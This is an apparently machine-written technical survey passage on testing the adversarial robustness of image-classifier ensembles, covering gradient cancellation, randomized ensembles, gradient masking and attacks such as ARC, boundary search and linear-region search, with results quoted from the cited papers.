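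They do not use critical points or overshooting to explain any of these results. Their earlier MNIST paper mentions local minima, but only in weight space.

The diversified ensembles were also less confident when they were wrong. The first version measures this as the share of cases in which an ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over thresholds for certainty. At ε = 50 under PGD, the score was 48.0% for the combined method and 30.3% for the ordinary ensemble. Lower confidence in wrong predictions could help a hospital that refers uncertain cases to a doctor.

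All the attacks on these ensembles targeted only one of the three networks. The accuracies therefore measure how well a perturbation made for one network transfers to the average of all three, and an attacker with access to the whole ensemble could probably reduce them further.

Attacks on whole ensembles have exposed large gaps of this kind. MORA, a 2022 attack designed for ensembles, reduced the accuracy of most ensemble defences in its evaluation to zero or nearly zero. It adjusts the weight of each model's gradient as it runs. When opposed gradients of the same length are weighted equally, they cancel and leave the attack without a direction. Unequal weights make the sum nonzero, so the attack can move the image to a point where the gradients are no longer opposed.

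## Testing models whose gradients cancel or mislead

Before MORA, attacks that averaged the models' gradients made one kind of defence look much stronger than it was. Pinot and colleagues proposed this defence in 2020. It trains two or more classifiers and picks one at random for each input. The attacker may know every classifier and how likely it is to be picked, but not which one will handle the input.

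The accuracy of such a randomized ensemble on an input is the total probability of the classifiers that get it right. If two classifiers are equally likely, a perturbation that fools only one of them cuts the accuracy on that input to 50%. Opposed boundaries can therefore limit the harm from an attack but not prevent it.

### Why an averaged gradient can miss

Pinot and colleagues tested their defence with PGD on the average loss, weighting each classifier by its probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, worked out what this attack does to linear two-class models. With cross-entropy loss, it follows the gradient

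−Σ α_i (1 − p_i) ∇m_i

where α_i is the probability of picking classifier i, p_i is its confidence in the correct class and m_i is its margin. A single linear classifier whose weights are a mixture of the others would give a gradient in the same direction. Each PGD step in effect attacks this mixture, which may not resemble any classifier in the ensemble.

In an invented example, two equally likely classifiers have margin gradients of length one with a cosine similarity of −0.98. Both boundaries are 0.5 away from x, and the budget is a Euclidean distance of 1. The averaged gradient is a tenth as long as either model's own loss gradient. A full step along it lowers both margins from 0.5 to 0.4, so both models still classify x correctly, although a step of 0.5 straight toward either boundary would reach it.

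A random start would usually make the attack work in this case. If the starting point is slightly nearer to A's boundary, A is less confident there and its gradient gets more weight, so later steps tend to move toward A's boundary.

Random starts do not help if the averaged loss is misleading. Suppose the two models' gradients are orthogonal and both boundaries are 0.8 away. A full step in the averaged direction lowers both margins by 0.71, to 0.09, and fools neither model. The average loss there is 0.65. A full step straight toward one boundary fools that model, but gives an average loss of only 0.58. PGD can therefore find the highest average loss within the budget and still miss the inputs that fool a model.

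Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that PGD on the average loss is "inconsistent" for randomized ensembles. When every classifier is right on the unaltered input, the attack may fail to find a perturbation within the budget that would fool one of them, even if such a perturbation exists.

### Attacking one classifier at a time

Their alternative, ARC, goes through the classifiers in order of probability. For each one, it finds the direction u of the nearest boundary and the distance ζ to it. It adds βu to the current perturbation δ and rescales the sum to the full length ε. If ζ is less than ε, it sets β slightly above

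ε·|ζ + c| / (ε − ζ)

where c is the distance that δ has already moved the input away from that boundary. This is enough to push the rescaled perturbation across the boundary, whatever δ was. ARC keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's accuracy does not rise.

For linear two-class models, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent, though it may not find the most damaging perturbation. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, where ARC replaces each model with a linear approximation, takes a short step and repeats. ARC also has to compare the boundaries with every other class, but on CIFAR-100, checking only four of these classes made it more than 14 times faster without weakening the attack.

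Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt the defence by adversarially training one network and then training a second on adversarial examples made against the first. The table shows accuracy with a max-norm budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, averaged gradients | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
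| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

Every pair looks at least 9 points more accurate than the single network under the averaged-gradient attack, but is less accurate than that network under ARC.

A simple calculation would have shown that the 61.1% accuracy reported in the first row was impossible. Under the averaged-gradient attack, the best probability of picking the first network was about 0.9. PGD fools this network on 54.3% of the images, and the second network alone has no robustness. An attacker could use a perturbation made for the first network wherever one exists and one made for the second everywhere else. Even if no perturbation ever fooled both networks, this would reduce the pair's accuracy to at most about 46.5%.

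If every perturbation that fooled the first network also fooled the second, the accuracy would be about 41.1%. ARC's result of 40.7% is close to this, which suggests the two networks share most of their adversarial examples. ARC may also be a slightly stronger attack than PGD on the first network, which would explain part of the difference.

Optimizing the average loss more thoroughly did not lower the ResNet-20 pair's measured accuracy, which rose from 61.1% to 62.8% with a random start and was 63.0% with ten restarts. This fits the orthogonal example better than simple cancellation, which a random start would normally break. Dbouk and Shanbhag do not report the angle between the two networks' gradients in their main experiments, so the cause is not certain.

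They also tested an ensemble of three networks trained with DVERGE, each picked with equal probability. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the perturbations targeted one of the other two, but none when the perturbations targeted the network itself. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% against an attack using averaged gradients and 14.9% against ARC.

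The second figure implies that one perturbation fooled all three networks on at least 55% of the images. If at least one network classified an image correctly, the accuracy on that image was at least a third, so this happened on at most 45% of the images. If the 87% figure was for the same budget, low transfer between the networks gave almost no protection against perturbations made for all of them.

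### When picking at random can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derived an exact condition for two classifiers to do better together. Let η₁ and η₂ be their adversarial risks, meaning the share of inputs on which some perturbation within the budget makes each of them wrong. Let q be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but never both with the same perturbation. Picking each with a probability of one half gives a risk of

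(η₁ + η₂ − q) / 2

This is lower than the better classifier's risk only if q is greater than |η₁ − η₂|. Otherwise, the best choice is to always use the better classifier. No other probabilities, such as the 0.9 and 0.1 in the broken defence, can be the only best choice.

The quantity q counts the inputs at which two vulnerable models have opposed boundaries. The formula contains no gradients, so opposing the gradients helps only if it raises q without making the individual models much weaker. Even then the gain is limited, because the risk of a random pair is at least the smaller of half the more vulnerable model's risk and the less vulnerable model's full risk.

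The 2023 paper also proposes BARRE, a training method that starts with one adversarially trained network and trains each later one on perturbations made against the whole randomized ensemble. With four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under ARC was 52.1%, compared with 48.7% for a single network. Choosing at random among separately trained networks gave 51.4%, so most of the gain did not depend on BARRE.

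Accuracy with two BARRE networks was 50.5%. If the two are equally vulnerable, the formula gives a q of about 3.6% of the test images, although an attacker can fool each network on about 51%. Dbouk and Shanbhag say that a large q is hard to achieve because perturbations transfer between networks.

### Masked gradients behind a random choice

Random selection can also hide the weakness of models whose gradients are already misleading. Boytsov and colleagues built their gradient-masking classifiers by placing a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. The denoiser barely changed the image, but it made the whole model's gradient a poor guide for attacks.

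They tested these models with AutoAttack, a widely used package that combines gradient attacks such as Auto-PGD with Square, a random search that uses only the model's outputs. For randomized ensembles, they used the package's averaged-gradient version and added Square. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The bypass attacks skipped the denoiser and used gradients from the classifier behind it.

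| Model | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Bypass attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of three, ordinary ResNet-18 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| Random choice of three, ordinary vision transformer | 96% | 74% | 1% |
| One model, classifier adversarially trained at 2/255 | 95.2% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice of three, classifiers adversarially trained at 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

The ensemble with the highest apparent accuracy, 90.8%, has a real accuracy of at most about 18%. The ensembles whose accuracy the bypass attack reduced to almost zero had scored 70% and 74% under AutoAttack. Each figure comes from a sample of 500 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but these gaps are far larger.

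The Square attack caused most of the errors in the single adversarially trained model because it does not depend on gradients, but it was nearly useless against the corresponding ensemble. Square keeps a change to the input if the loss rises, and a rise may be hard to detect when each query goes to a different model.

The researchers know the real accuracy here only because they knew what to bypass. Boytsov and colleagues describe two warning signs that do not require this knowledge. The first is that an attack using only outputs does better than one using gradients. This did not happen with an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, which kept an accuracy of 53% under PGD with estimated gradients and 42% under PGD with exact ones. The second is that accuracy stays above zero, as it did for the masked models, even when the budget covers the whole pixel range and the attacker can replace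 the image with any other.

Averaged gradients still work well against some randomized ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues built one from three different architectures, all adversarially trained at 2/255, with no denoiser. Ordinary PGD, which used a randomly chosen model's gradient at each step, left accuracy at 64%. AutoAttack with averaged gradients reduced it to 29%, about the same as the models' average accuracy when attacked individually. Averaging is reliable only when the models share a harmful direction, so an evaluation needs to attack them both together and separately.

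### Measuring along the step

We can test an opposed pair for overshoot by recording both models' margins at several fractions of A's step. At each fraction, we divide the actual rise in B's margin by the rise that B's gradient predicts. This ratio stays near 1 while the gradient is accurate, reaches 0 when B's margin returns to its starting value, and turns negative when the margin falls below that value.

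The same ratio can be computed for the loss. In the earlier worked example of two opposed models, the predicted fall in B's loss is 0.2t and the actual fall is 0.2t − 2t², so the ratio is 1 − 10t. It is 0.5 at t = 0.05, 0 at t = 0.1 and −5 at t = 0.6, where both models are wrong. Measuring only at t = 0.6 would miss the benefit from the opposed gradients that a measurement at t = 0.05 would show.

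This test avoids judging a whole line by its end point. It takes little compute, because each additional point requires one evaluation of each model and no new gradient. It can miss an interval of errors narrower than the spacing between points, and it covers only one line.

An attack designed for a pair of models can search away from that line. Both models are wrong only if the larger of their two margins is negative, so the attack should lower the larger margin. Raising the average of the two losses can still increase one model's margin. A randomized ensemble calls for a different objective, because fooling either model already reduces accuracy.

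### When ten steps are not enough

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, compare the predicted and actual effects of an attack on single networks. "Budget" in their title refers to the computing effort of the attack, while the limit on the perturbation stays fixed. Let M be the margin at x over the second-ranked class, L the fall in M that the gradient predicts for a full step, D₁ the actual fall after that step, and D_k the largest fall found after adding k-step PGD. They define three numbers:

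λ = M/L  κ = (L − D₁)/L  ρ = (D_k − D₁)/L

The remaining margin, divided by L, is λ + κ − 1 − ρ, where κ is the shortfall of the single step and ρ, called drift, is the further reduction caused by the iterated attack.

In the earlier example of a full step that misses its target, the margin was 0.5 − 3t + 3t². The predicted fall over the full step is 3, but the margin ends where it started, so κ is 1. If the iterated attack finds the lowest point, at t = 0.5, ρ is 0.25. A κ above 1 would mean that the step increased the margin. A κ between 0 and 1 is ambiguous, because the margin may have fallen and then started to rise, or may only have fallen more slowly than predicted. Measuring the margin at points along the line can distinguish these cases.

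Huang and colleagues froze 42 pretrained image networks, trained a linear classifier on top of each, and tested them with perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε = 0.25. Each evaluation used five restarts at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10. One vision transformer, ViT-B/16, kept 60.1% of its correct predictions under ten-step PGD but only 8.4% under 200 steps. The same increase in steps lowered the figure for another, DINO ViT-S/16, by only 2 percentage points.

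Across the 42 networks, the median drift after ten steps predicted the later loss well (rank correlation 0.811), but the share of predictions that survived those steps did not (−0.006). In a sample of 600 perturbations, drift also closely tracked the extra harm from movement at right angles to the original gradient (0.982). Testing several lengths along one line would therefore have missed most of that harm.

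Some images had both a large shortfall and a large drift, which cancelled each other in the final margin. In one network, among images with similar results after ten steps, 33.3% of those with this cancellation survived 200 steps, compared with 91.7% of those where both were small. So an attack whose result appears to match the gradient's prediction may have followed a very different path.

Going from 10 to 200 steps raised the total computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. If there is time for only 11 long evaluations, choosing the networks with the most drift would find 11 of the 17 that lose at least 20 points, compared with 5 if the networks were chosen by best ten-step accuracy.

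These results concern single networks and mostly very small perturbations. A separate max-norm test limited perturbations to 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the usual ImageNet limit. Four adversarially trained networks lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps, so the large losses may be less common in robust models.

### Step sizes and restarts

Smaller steps reduce overshoot in an iterated attack, while larger ones cross small bumps in the loss. Running the attack with several step sizes gives both benefits but multiplies the computation by the number of sizes. Auto-PGD avoids most of this extra computation by adapting the step size during a single run. Taking more steps removes the error of stopping early if the attack is still making progress. If fixed-step PGD has entered a cycle, as Doldo and colleagues observed in 2025, more steps only revisit the same points.

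Restarts make an attack less dependent on a misleading gradient at the original image, but the computation grows in proportion to their number. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness using established attacks*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) ran PGD from up to 10,000 starts on an MNIST network trained against max-norm perturbations. With a Euclidean budget of 2, accuracy was 81.2% after one start and 53.6% after 10,000. A different kind of search reduced it to 3.2%, so PGD with 10,000 starts had missed adversarial examples for about half of the images.

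### Starting where the model is already wrong

A search can avoid the gradient at the original image by starting from the other side of the boundary. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) start from the nearest image that the model labels differently. They halve the line between the two images up to ten times to find a point on the boundary, then move along the boundary toward the original image.

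At each step, the attack treats the boundary as locally flat and looks for the point on it closest to the original image, within the valid pixel range and a maximum step length. It uses gradients of the difference between class scores, and only near the boundary, where predictions are uncertain. It therefore avoids both the tiny loss gradients of confident predictions and any gradient masking confined to the area around the original image. The attack outputs a distance to the boundary and succeeds for every perturbation budget at least that large.

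On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a max-norm budget of 0.0006, accuracy was 51.0% under PGD and 37.0% under this attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 60.1% under PGD and 49.1% under this attack. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the two results differed by only 0.1 percentage points, so misleading gradients had not weakened PGD there.

The Euclidean version needed about 10 to 20 model queries to get close to its final result, while an older attack needed several hundred. PGD is slightly ahead for the first few queries, while the Euclidean version finds its first boundary point. The search can also settle on a part of the boundary that is not the closest. Using one run and one setting instead of five runs and eight settings weakened the attack by 15% to 19%.

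Brendel and colleagues tested single models, but they note that the method extends to other definitions of success if a differentiable function describes the boundary. For a pair, this function could be the larger of the two margins. The search can start from any image of another class that both models classify correctly, because neither model assigns it the original label. The function has a kink where the two margins are equal. For a nearly opposed linear pair with equally distant boundaries, the closest common adversarial example lies exactly on that kink, so the search would need care there.

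### Solving one linear region at a time

The search that reduced the MNIST network's accuracy to 3.2% relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. Finding the closest misclassified point within one linear region is a convex problem: minimize the length of δ while another class scores at least as high as the correct one and x + δ stays in the region. The scores are exactly linear there, so the solution does not depend on extrapolating a gradient.

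A large network has too many regions to check them all. Croce and colleagues start from a misclassified point near the boundary, pick random points around the closest misclassified point found so far, and solve the problem in each new region. The method doesn't follow the loss in steps, so it can't overshoot, but its random sampling can miss the region that contains the closest adversarial example.

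On MNIST, they checked up to 500 regions from each of five starting points, with up to 500 solver iterations per region. That allows 1.25 million iterations per image, but the solver stops early if a region cannot improve on the best result. Across all their tests, model accuracy under their attack was never more than 5 percentage points above the lowest under any attack. Each competing attack left accuracy at least 50 points above the lowest in at least one test. On CIFAR-10, however, the older Carlini-Wagner attack was slightly stronger on average.

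The same idea could apply to two ReLU networks, since both are linear where their linear regions overlap. The problem remains convex if it requires a specific wrong class to beat the correct one in each network. With ten classes, each region has 81 combinations of wrong classes, so the amount of computation rises sharply.

### What only a guarantee can rule out

A failed search does not rule out a common adversarial example. The distance these searches find is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, while a formal guarantee gives a lower bound. Finding the exact distance is NP-hard in general.

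Robustness guarantees tend to cover small perturbations. Brendel and colleagues tested a provably trained MNIST network with a claimed accuracy of 94.2% under any max-norm perturbation up to 0.1. At 0.15, which the guarantee didn't cover, its accuracy was 76.5% under PGD and 69.5% under the boundary attack. Croce and colleagues wrote in 2019 that guarantees were still difficult to obtain for larger networks or perturbations. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, has since made guarantees against Euclidean-norm perturbations feasible on ImageNet.

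If one model of a pair is guaranteed to resist every perturbation within a given budget at an image, no perturbation within that budget can fool both models, whatever the second model's gradient is. To prove that opposed gradients protect the pair, a guarantee has to show that no single perturbation within the budget fools both models at images where an attacker can fool each one alone.
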